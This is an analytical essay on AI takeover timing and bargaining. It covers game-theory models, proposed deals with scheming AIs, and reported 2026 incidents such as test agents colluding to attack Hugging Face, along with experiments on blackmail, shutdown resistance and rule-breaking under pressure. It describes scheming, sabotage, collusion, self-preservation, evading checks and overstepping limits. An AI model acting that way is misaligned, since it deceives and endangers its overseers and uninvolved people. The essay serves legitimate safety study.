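If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000, which is called a prisoner's dilemma.

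Salib and Goldstein argue that current law puts the two sides in this game. AI systems are property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the government would almost certainly take the company's side, so the AI would have a motive to disempower everyone who might intervene. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

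A right not to be deleted can produce peace, but only with certain payoffs. In a second version of the game, people exploit the AI but may not destroy it. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack in the original game is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. They must give it more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting it at all. No version of the right then produces a stable peace. People could also repeal the right later, and the AI would have reason to expect that because honouring the right costs them money.

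Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They expect humans and AIs to make many small trades that each benefit both sides a little. People might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure, for example. Over time, the expected gains from further trade could outweigh the gains from an attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. Salib and Goldstein do not expect the two sides to sign an enforceable contract against destroying each other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue.

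In the table above, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's peaceful payoff to remove the temptation to attack. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to fight than to trade, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. That much trade would make peace possible, but each side would still have to trust the other to choose it.

Contract rights could also help a patient AI become rich and indispensable before it turned on people, as in Yampolskiy's scenario. Salib and Goldstein think the worry that AIs would use these rights to gain power is less serious than it appears. However, they aim their proposal at AIs of moderate power, and accept that a system able to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people. The rights would also do little for a model about to be retired, unless something it owned could keep serving its goals afterwards.

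### Deals with an AI that expects to be replaced

*Making deals with early schemers*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to compensate such a model. The post describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI does most of a company's programming in March 2028. The AI is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its work while quietly sabotaging safety research. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which takes over. A deal with the earlier model might have prevented this.

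The post defines an early schemer as one with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The schemer's main alternative to a deal with people is to help a later AI seize power and hope that this AI will share its goals or reward it. As with Carlsmith's chain of successors, that could easily fail. People have an advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can negotiate with the schemer directly.

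Under the proposed deal, the AI would stop its sabotage and demonstrate how it could deceive people. It would report security holes and any secret signals that copies of it use to cooperate, and contribute useful research and advice. In return, people would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend the money on almost anything harmless, such as a favourite charity or computing time to work out what it values. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the agreement.

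An AI with modest goals is the easiest to satisfy, but a promise of future resources could also attract one that wants as much of the universe as possible. Suppose such an AI has a 0.5% chance of ending up with everything through a successor. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that people will keep their word, a promise of 1% of future resources is worth 0.6% to it, which is more than 0.5%, so it should accept. With the same trust in people, an AI with a 30% chance of taking over would want at least half of everything. Not aging makes a deal easier, because a patient AI can wait decades to receive its share, whereas one that heavily discounts the future would need it sooner.

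Redwood Research regards credibility as the main obstacle. An AI is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract itself. Even negotiating is a large risk for it, because it may reveal that it is misaligned and then forget the conversation, while people remember it. Developers can train models on invented facts, and people routinely include falsehoods in prompts, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test.

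People could make their promises more believable by setting up the foundation in advance, paying immediately when they can verify what the AI has done, and compensating it for admitting that it is misaligned. The post suggests that companies could also reserve a marker for messages in which they never lie. People can offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but an implausibly generous offer might look like a trick.

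The AI's promises are unreliable too. A model might agree to a deal and forget it by its next task, or claim to be a schemer when it has nothing to disclose. The post recommends paying only AIs that really are scheming and able to help, although that could be hard to establish at the time. It proposes testing deals on models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities, and then paying those models as agreed. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights asks for nothing in return, so it is not a deal of this kind, but a later model could check whether the company had kept it.

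### How long peace pays

Trade, persuasion and appeals for legal rights usually suit a weak AI better than an attack, because it may survive a refusal and be able to try again later. It can also benefit from human factories and power stations without capturing them. If it attacked and failed, it would probably lose everything and make people more suspicious of similar systems. This is the best peaceful version of the argument from agelessness, since an AI with plenty of time can gain influence slowly.

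However, the stronger the AI becomes, the larger the share it needs to be offered to keep the peace. The table shows the smallest yearly share that the AI should accept instead of fighting, using the earlier example in which the sides share $100 a year and war costs each of them a one-off $200.

| AI's chance of winning | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | $3 |
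| 30% | $10 | $28 |
| 60% | $40 | $58 |
| 90% | $70 | $88 |

The patient AI demands more because it spreads the cost of the war over a longer future. If both sides are equally patient, the range of acceptable bargains is $40 wide in the middle column but only $4 wide in the last one, where a small error about the AI's strength could lead to war. War would deter a patient AI more if it permanently ruined part of what the two sides were fighting over, because the AI would then suffer the loss every year.

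Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could stay worthwhile long after AIs surpass people at every task. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and a person needs ten hours to do bookkeeping that the AI could finish in one. If the person charges $20 an hour, the AI pays $200 and saves an hour worth $1,000. The AI gains from this trade only while computing power is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it has no reason to hire the bookkeeper. Even when trade is profitable, the AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use.

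People therefore cannot rely on a bargain with a weak AI to restrain it once it is strong. They benefit most from deals that leave them with something lasting, such as knowledge of a security hole or proof that a model is misaligned. Redwood Research wants to make deals of this kind with early scheming AIs.

A peaceful settlement can also be very bad. In Fearon's model, some bargain is better for both sides than war, however unequal they are. But if an AI had a 99% chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would accept no less than about $99 of the $100 at stake. People might agree to that, and if they could never reverse the agreement, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe without any confrontation.

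## Whether some systems would act too early and give warning

The calculation of the best moment to attack assumed that an AI knows its chance of winning. A real system would have to estimate that chance without having fought people before, and some systems would get it badly wrong. One that attacked too soon and failed would give people a warning shot, a failed or limited harmful act that alerts them to a larger danger. More patient systems might then have less time to prepare than they had expected.

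### The most overconfident system attacks first

The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, expects that if many AIs are hostile, some will act too early and give warning. In a well-known video of an online game, a player named Leeroy Jenkins charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. In titotal's view, a foolish AI could ruin the plans of cleverer ones in the same way.

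Very capable people can still be foolish. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and Nikola Tesla denied that electrons exist. An AI could likewise be superhuman at mathematics but hopeless at predicting how governments would react to an attack.

In a simulation by titotal, a thousand hostile AIs secretly prepare to attack. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, say 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 12. The first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years, because the AI with the lowest guess attacks first. With only 10 AIs, it most often comes at about 7.5 years, which is still too early.

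In another version, developers release new models over five years. The preparation a model actually needs falls from 10 years for the earliest to 1 year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the models' guesses falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median attacker was 7.6 years short of the preparation it needed. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, so the worst models gave warning before the best ones could act.

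The AIs can win if takeover is so hard at first that even the overconfident ones plan to wait for decades. In a 50-year version, the earliest AIs need 100 years of preparation and the latest need only one. An early AI that is 30 years too optimistic still plans to attack around year 70, but a later, better AI has already attacked by then. When titotal cut the preparation time for the earliest AIs from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

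These are toy models with invented numbers, as titotal stresses. They also show when the first attack comes but not whether it fails. If an AI needs ten years to reach an 80% chance of winning, and its chance rises along the same kind of curve as in the best-moment example, an attack at 3.8 years would succeed 46% of the time, and in those cases people would get no warning. An early attack is likely to fail only if the chance of success stays low until late in the preparation, or if AIs that judge their chances badly are also bad at fighting. titotal suggests the second, which seems plausible.

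### Copies, caution and fast growth

The simulated AIs also guess independently of one another. If n of them do so, the probability that none has attacked by year t is

(1 − Φ((t − 10)/2))^n

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the median date of the first attack, which is slightly earlier than the most common date, and the chance that nobody attacks before year 10.

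| Independent guesses | Median first attack | Chance that nobody attacks too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 13% |
| 10 | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | practically none |

A thousand copies of one model learned from the same data, so their guesses are not independent. If one copy overestimates human defences, the rest probably do too. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the guesses comes from an error that all thousand share. The median first attack then comes at about 8 years, with a 14% chance that no copy attacks too early, much as if there were only three independent guesses. But if the shared error accounts for half the variance, the median is still about 5.5 years. The problem of the overconfident attacker therefore goes away only if the copies make very similar errors. Their errors may differ more than that, since copies doing different jobs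 see different information, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

A shared error can also produce a much larger premature attack, because copies that are all too optimistic by the same amount would strike together. People would notice the attack, but it would serve as a warning only if they survived it.

Caution would also make a premature attack less likely. In the simulation with a thousand independent guesses, the group would have an even chance of avoiding one if each AI added about 6.4 years to its own estimate. A clever AI might see the need to wait, because the first of a thousand AIs to attack has probably guessed too low. But all of them would have to be this careful. As titotal points out, an AI that puts an enormous value on winning might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a weak model that expects a better one to replace it has little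 reason to wait.

One AI's impatience can also lead others to act sooner. If a patient AI expects a foolish one to alert people at any moment, that risk adds to its loss from delay (d in the best-moment formula), so it attacks earlier. In a story by titotal, people catch an AI building a secret laboratory, and several dozen apparently well-behaved systems go rogue at once because they expect a crackdown.

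titotal accepts that this argument fails if a single system goes from harmless to unstoppable within days, because there wouldn't be many less capable systems plotting and spoiling its plan. Fewer developers and more uniform models also weaken the argument for the same reason, but to a lesser extent.

### Whether covert aims would show gradually

In the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one alignment researcher gave a different reason to expect warning. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given more freedom to act. The researcher doubts that one of these models would suddenly develop a secret wish to take over the world, care about nothing smaller, identify with its successors and wait several generations before acting. If the tendency to pursue hidden goals changes continuously from model to model,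 people should see it in minor misconduct well before any model could threaten everybody.

Another researcher replied that scheming AIs might be allies. A model that did not mind whether it or a successor took over would have good reason to wait. If models above one level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, people could study only the schemers too weak to hide. They would have to hope that whatever worked on those also worked on far more capable ones. Companies might also be too rushed to study the weaker ones properly. The first researcher agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to investigate, but still expected to learn something useful from current models, even if only that the problem was getting worse.

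A gradual change in aims is not enough to support the continuity argument, because models' ability to hide their aims may also be changing. Suppose that four successive models pursue hidden goals on 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of their tasks, and that people catch 90%, 50%, 10% and 1% of these cases. People would then see misconduct on 0.9%, 1%, 0.4% and 0.08% of tasks. The actual rate would double with each model, but the observed rate would fall after the second. These numbers are invented, but they show why a falling rate of visible misconduct is hard to interpret without an independent measure of how much people are missing.

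### Whether anyone would heed a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares think people may get warnings but should not rely on them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system capable of killing everybody would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster people survive would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies needed to hurry and build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

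Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, its developer retrains it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

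Both sides cite the September 11 attacks as evidence of how people react to shocks. According to titotal, the attacks and the Chernobyl accident show that people respond strongly to frightening new threats, even when fairly few people die. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They add that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic.

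These examples suggest that a terrible event is likely to provoke a strong reaction, but that what people do depends on the plans they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were ready to propose one. Their disagreement with titotal is therefore partly about how many attacks there would be. One failed attack by a weak AI is easy to explain away, but titotal imagines a series of attacks, each more competent than the last, and finds it hard to believe that people would ignore them all.

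Warnings could come from misuse or accidents as well as from a hostile AI. People could use AI to rob a bank or seize a company long before anyone could use it to seize the world, and a military drone could mistake paintball players for soldiers. Such events would probably make people more afraid of AI in general, but would reveal less about whether a capable system was hiding its intentions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

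In July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what some of them did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

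Kumari reports in *Decoded* that OpenAI at first described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check their methods. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing them. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

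Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model classified these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One refused to join for that reason, but none alerted a person. The agents worked hard to get round automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

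The agents acted without authorisation to complete a task, and they did real harm to a company that had nothing to do with the test. No one has shown that this was an attempt at takeover, and the motives that Wijk and colleagues describe do not include lasting control over people. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

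The attack poses a problem for the argument from agelessness. The agents broke into another company's computers within days of starting work, and they did so because of an impossible task and a mistaken belief about the scorer, not because of aging or a wish to rule. Nobody came close to dying, so the attack doesn't show that this sort of motive could lead to extinction, but it does show that an AI can start a conflict without any plan to win a wider one.

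About 95% of the simulated attackers were copies of a single unreleased model, and once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents then active on the message board joined it. This looks much more like one decision spreading through a group than hundreds of agents guessing independently.

The sacrifices that Yampolskiy's interviewer had read about also look different in the investigators' account. Some agents agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but might help the others learn about the scorer. Several of these agents were almost out of running time or thought they had already spoiled their chances. An agent with a large budget left was more reluctant, but others persuaded it. Agents with less to lose seem to have taken bigger risks, as the earlier calculations would predict, but other agents were also pressuring them.

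Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack seemed to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. The agents in the attack were hardly trying to deceive people, and she worries that later ones will, so this could be the last clear warning. A commenter suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding things and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so.

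The commenter's explanation fits the recorded motives better. But it doesn't remove Cotra's worry, because a lasting hidden operation might be just as useful to a system with a longer task. Her "more than half" is a judgement about scale, cooperation and deception, not a probability, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

### How companies and governments responded

The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

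OpenAI did respond to one warning. Wijk and colleagues recount that heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages the agents had been leaving each other. It approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had fixed a security fault, but the agents still had the same reasons to cheat.

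The response after the attack was much stronger. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that within days of OpenAI's admission in July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. In August, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding answers. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, records that in late September the company paused the training of its most advanced models and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

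In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring the company to monitor its agents and test them in secure conditions. The state calls the attack entirely foreseeable and, according to Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026), alleges at least 80 other incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

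This response was much stronger than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares said had met earlier signs of danger. A company gave up training time and delayed a valuable product even though nobody had died. But the response has mostly been about secure testing, monitoring and who is to blame, which is close to the narrow lesson Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Some critics think even the language of the debate helps the company. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow that describing a model as "going rogue" shifts the blame from the people who set up the test.

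People can also act on a warning only if they hear about it, and outsiders often had to expose these incidents. Vanguardia's *Esta es la cronología de los incidentes relacionados con la IA* reports that Google confirmed in September, after a newspaper asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal an agent's intrusion into a government health statistics site in June. The law may not fix this. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that European rules required a report of the Hugging Face attack but might not cover future incidents.

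More disclosures followed the first wave of reforms. In October, Anthropic revealed that during a test, its model Mythos 5 had invented false identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The company said it had found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) dates the incident to the summer, so the incident does not show that companies ignored the lessons of July. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

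It is less clear whether anybody has found the underlying cause. OpenAI let the investigators study its records for six days, but it could remove non-public information from their report, and the origins of the behaviour were outside their remit. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wants investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for studies that trace misconduct to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until developers can reliably trace misconduct to its cause and check their remedies, Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Apollo 1 remains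 a fair criticism.

In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of staff at an AI safety organisation still expects politicians and the public to react once the danger becomes real. They had pictured this happening over five to ten years, but the attack made them think that people may have between six months and two years. Four months after the attack, California had gone no further than filing a lawsuit.

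## How current models behave under threats of replacement and deadlines

By the earlier calculations, an AI that expects its developers to retire it soon has a reason to hurry, even though it does not age. Researchers have put current models in roughly that position by telling them that a shutdown is coming and leaving them a way to stop it. Some models then do things that would be alarming outside a test. But a model can misbehave this way without having worked out that its time is short. It might be protecting its task, repeating a science fiction plot or trying to solve what looks like a puzzle.

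### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that the researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Thorstad reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Several other models also tried blackmail, and most of the 16 did something comparable, such as corporate spying, when the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options.

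*I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that the study tested models facing competing goals and models facing replacement. A model whose goal conflicts with the company's aims may work against the company even when nobody plans to switch it off, so its behaviour isn't evidence of how models act when time is short. A model threatened with replacement does have little time left, like a ruler about to lose office. But replacement also interrupts the model's work, and if the successor will have different goals, a model that resists may be protecting its goal rather than itself.

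The blackmail scenario combines a deadline, a secret to exploit and the lack of a milder alternative, so a high rate of blackmail cannot show how much the deadline contributed. In another scenario, which the researchers called "highly improbable", an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and models often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency. This result suggests that some models will choose serious harm in a fictional scenario, but not that they do so because of time pressure.

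Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. An early, unreleased version of that model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of a similar scenario. According to CMOtech, the researchers raised this rate by strengthening the "desperate" pattern and lowered it by strengthening the "calm" one. The Decoder reports that the "desperate" pattern spikes while the model weighs its options.

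Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring urgency directly, because changing the pattern changed the behaviour. It does not show that the model feels desperate or has estimated how long it has left. Emotion patterns could also push the model towards shortcuts in coding, so they may reflect difficulty in general.

Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero for blackmail. Anthropic had written training stories in which fictional AIs in similar trouble behave well and explain why. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment more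 broadly, despite being very unlike the tests.

A score of zero could therefore come from better values or from familiarity with this kind of scenario. Anthropic's results with the stories are some evidence for better values. But the later case of Mythos 5 and the software maintainer shows that good behaviour in the email scenario does not rule out coercion to complete another task.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

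Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model solved a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

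Much of the resistance depended on the instructions. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Models were less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to do so appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

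One result fits a survival motive better than the others. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that models in Palisade Research's experiment resisted more when told they would never run again. This message raises the system's effective hazard, so a system that wanted to keep running should resist more. But the message also makes the situation more dramatic, and a model imitating fiction might respond the same way.

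Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to distinguish a survival motive from confusion about instructions in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar test in which shutdown would stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from submitting its answers. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately ran the shutdown command.

| Instructions and situation | Immediate compliance |
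|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before the task, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The measure counts a model as failing even if it only looks at a file before shutting down, so the 7% does not mean the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the versions corresponding to the last three rows, over 500 runs each.

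A strong wish to survive does not easily explain the last two rows. Gemini accepted permanent replacement when its instructions made clear which one took priority, and it accepted shutdown even under the original instructions once it had nothing left to finish. The results are consistent with a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override, and they can't rule out rare resistance. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in a thousand runs, and a company running a hundred thousand such agents could expect about 300 to resist.

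Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. In the DeepMind team's test, they also worked less well than the team's own prompts. The disagreement is partly about how much one can conclude when an instruction works. One commenter argues that telling a model to accept shutdown may stop that behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it, because staying on is useful for almost any task. A model could work this out again in every conversation without having any lasting wish to survive.

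One of the researchers replied that a goal confined to a single conversation is much easier to control than one the model has in every conversation. Developers could state in each prompt which limits override the task. The reply is reasonable as long as models follow those limits.

### Deadlines and other kinds of pressure

These shutdown tests vary threats and instructions more than the length of deadlines. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) included deadlines when it tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on 979 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that spread or extend their control.

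In each scenario, an agent had a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions named the harmful tool, forbade its use and described the consequences. The safe tool always failed with an error the agent could not fix. The researchers then sent up to twelve messages that put increasing pressure on the agent, first from automated systems and eventually from senior executives. The agent had up to twelve turns after each message, and the run ended if it used the harmful tool.

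Each run used one of six kinds of pressure. The table gives averages across the twelve models.

| Pressure | Runs in which the agent used the harmful tool |
|---|---|
| None yet | 18.6% |
| Offers of power and recognition | 42.8% |
| Threats to the agent itself, including replacement | 45.3% |
| Time | 46.4% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% |
| Financial losses | 49.0% |

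Time pressure was associated with an increase of about 28 percentage points, but this figure does not isolate the effect of a shorter deadline. As the deadline shrank from over six months to under an hour, the messages also described worse consequences of delay and greater urgency, offered more resources, and announced closer monitoring, from once a month to once a second. An offer of more power had almost as large an effect as this combination. Threats of replacement had a smaller effect than four of the other five kinds of pressure, so the agents do not seem to have been especially sensitive to threats to their own survival.

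The averages also combine very different rates for individual models. Under time pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 81.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 15.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was lower under threats to itself, at 9.7%.

Another difficulty is that agents under pressure had more chances to misbehave. The 18.6% covers only the first round, while the other figures cover up to thirteen rounds. For example, o3 used the harmful tool in 2.2% of first rounds. If it had the same independent chance in every round, the total would be

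1 − (1 − 0.022)^13 ≈ 25%

which is about twice the 12.6% recorded under time pressure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 3.7% but reached 80.2%. Repetition could therefore account for all of o3's increase, but for only part of Gemini's. The calculation exaggerates the effect of repetition, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again in the same scenario. Runs of equal length with neutral messages would be a better comparison.

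The timing of the failures is also evidence against a simple deadline effect. Across all kinds of pressure, about three quarters of the harmful choices occurred by the end of the round containing the third message, and only 1.4% followed the last and most extreme message. Agents that were easily tempted had already dropped out by then, so later deadlines may still have had an effect.

Other research suggests that models can have incentives to break rules even without a deadline. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models worked in simulated economic settings. They broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases when neither the user nor another character asked them to. GPT-5.4 did so in 11.4% of cases without such a request, and in 11.3% and 9.4% of cases in the two conditions with outside pressure. The study connects this with a problem in organisations, where people pursuing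 a performance target may neglect a rule that the target leaves out.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) studied agents that were under time pressure and blocked from using some resources. The agents gave up safety to complete the task and described their violations as necessary compromises to help the user. This fits the results of PropensityBench, where the most common excuse was that the task required the harmful tool. But as evidence about haste, the study has the same weakness, because an agent that cannot finish by permitted means has a reason to break the rules even when it has plenty of time.

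### Money now or money later

A more direct way to measure patience is to offer a model a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the model valued a dollar after that delay at 50 cents today.

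They compared the results with the exponential discounting used in the earlier calculations and with a hyperbolic formula. With n as the delay in months and k as the strength of discounting, the hyperbolic formula values one future dollar today at

1/(1 + kn)

The hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's choices much better, and generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The formula describes someone who discounts steeply over short delays but less steeply over longer ones. If k is 0.1, a dollar in one month is worth 91 cents today and a dollar in five years is worth 14 cents. An exponential discounter who also valued the dollar in one month at 91 cents would value the dollar in five years at a third of a cent.

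Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbolic discounter can still be hasty when a reward is immediately available. With a discount parameter k of 0.1 per month, it would take $100 today over $115 in two months. If both payments were a year further away, it would choose the $115, whereas an exponential discounter would make the same choice in both cases. If an AI discounted success in a takeover hyperbolically, it could plan to wait and then abandon the plan when an opportunity arrived.

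Answers about money probably do not reveal anything so deep. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with inconsistent discount curves from their main analysis, so the published curves describe only models that were consistent enough to measure. A model also has no obvious use for $1,000. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model said that it had no personal preference and had estimated a typical human's choice. Models cannot always explain their answers accurately, but this explanation is plausible for a system trained on human writing and asked a standard psychology question.

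*EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose on behalf of a user, who can receive $100 now or another amount after a delay of between one month and five years. The test converts the choices into an annual interest rate and separately scores how consistently the model follows it. At a continuously compounded rate of 5%, $100 now is worth the same as about $128 in five years. Other questions state the user's interest rate to check whether the model can apply it. The test is useful for judging financial advice but not for measuring the model's own patience.

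The language of a prompt can also affect how much a model appears to discount the future. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in languages that differ in how strongly their grammar marks the future. The estimated annual discount rate was 172–195% for languages with weak marking and 195–221% for those with strong marking. At a rate of 200%, a dollar in a year is worth 33 cents today. GPT-3.5's choices also tended to depend first on the date and then on the amount, a pattern that no ordinary discount rate captures well. The model is old, but the result shows why a preference measured in one set of prompts may not describe a stable trait.

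Newer work examines a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses choices that the model makes with a single word or symbol, so that researchers can alter its internal activity and see whether the choice changes. It also treats stability across contexts as something to test. Such experiments could identify what causes a model's choices about delayed rewards, but whether the same causes affect its behaviour before a shutdown is a separate question.

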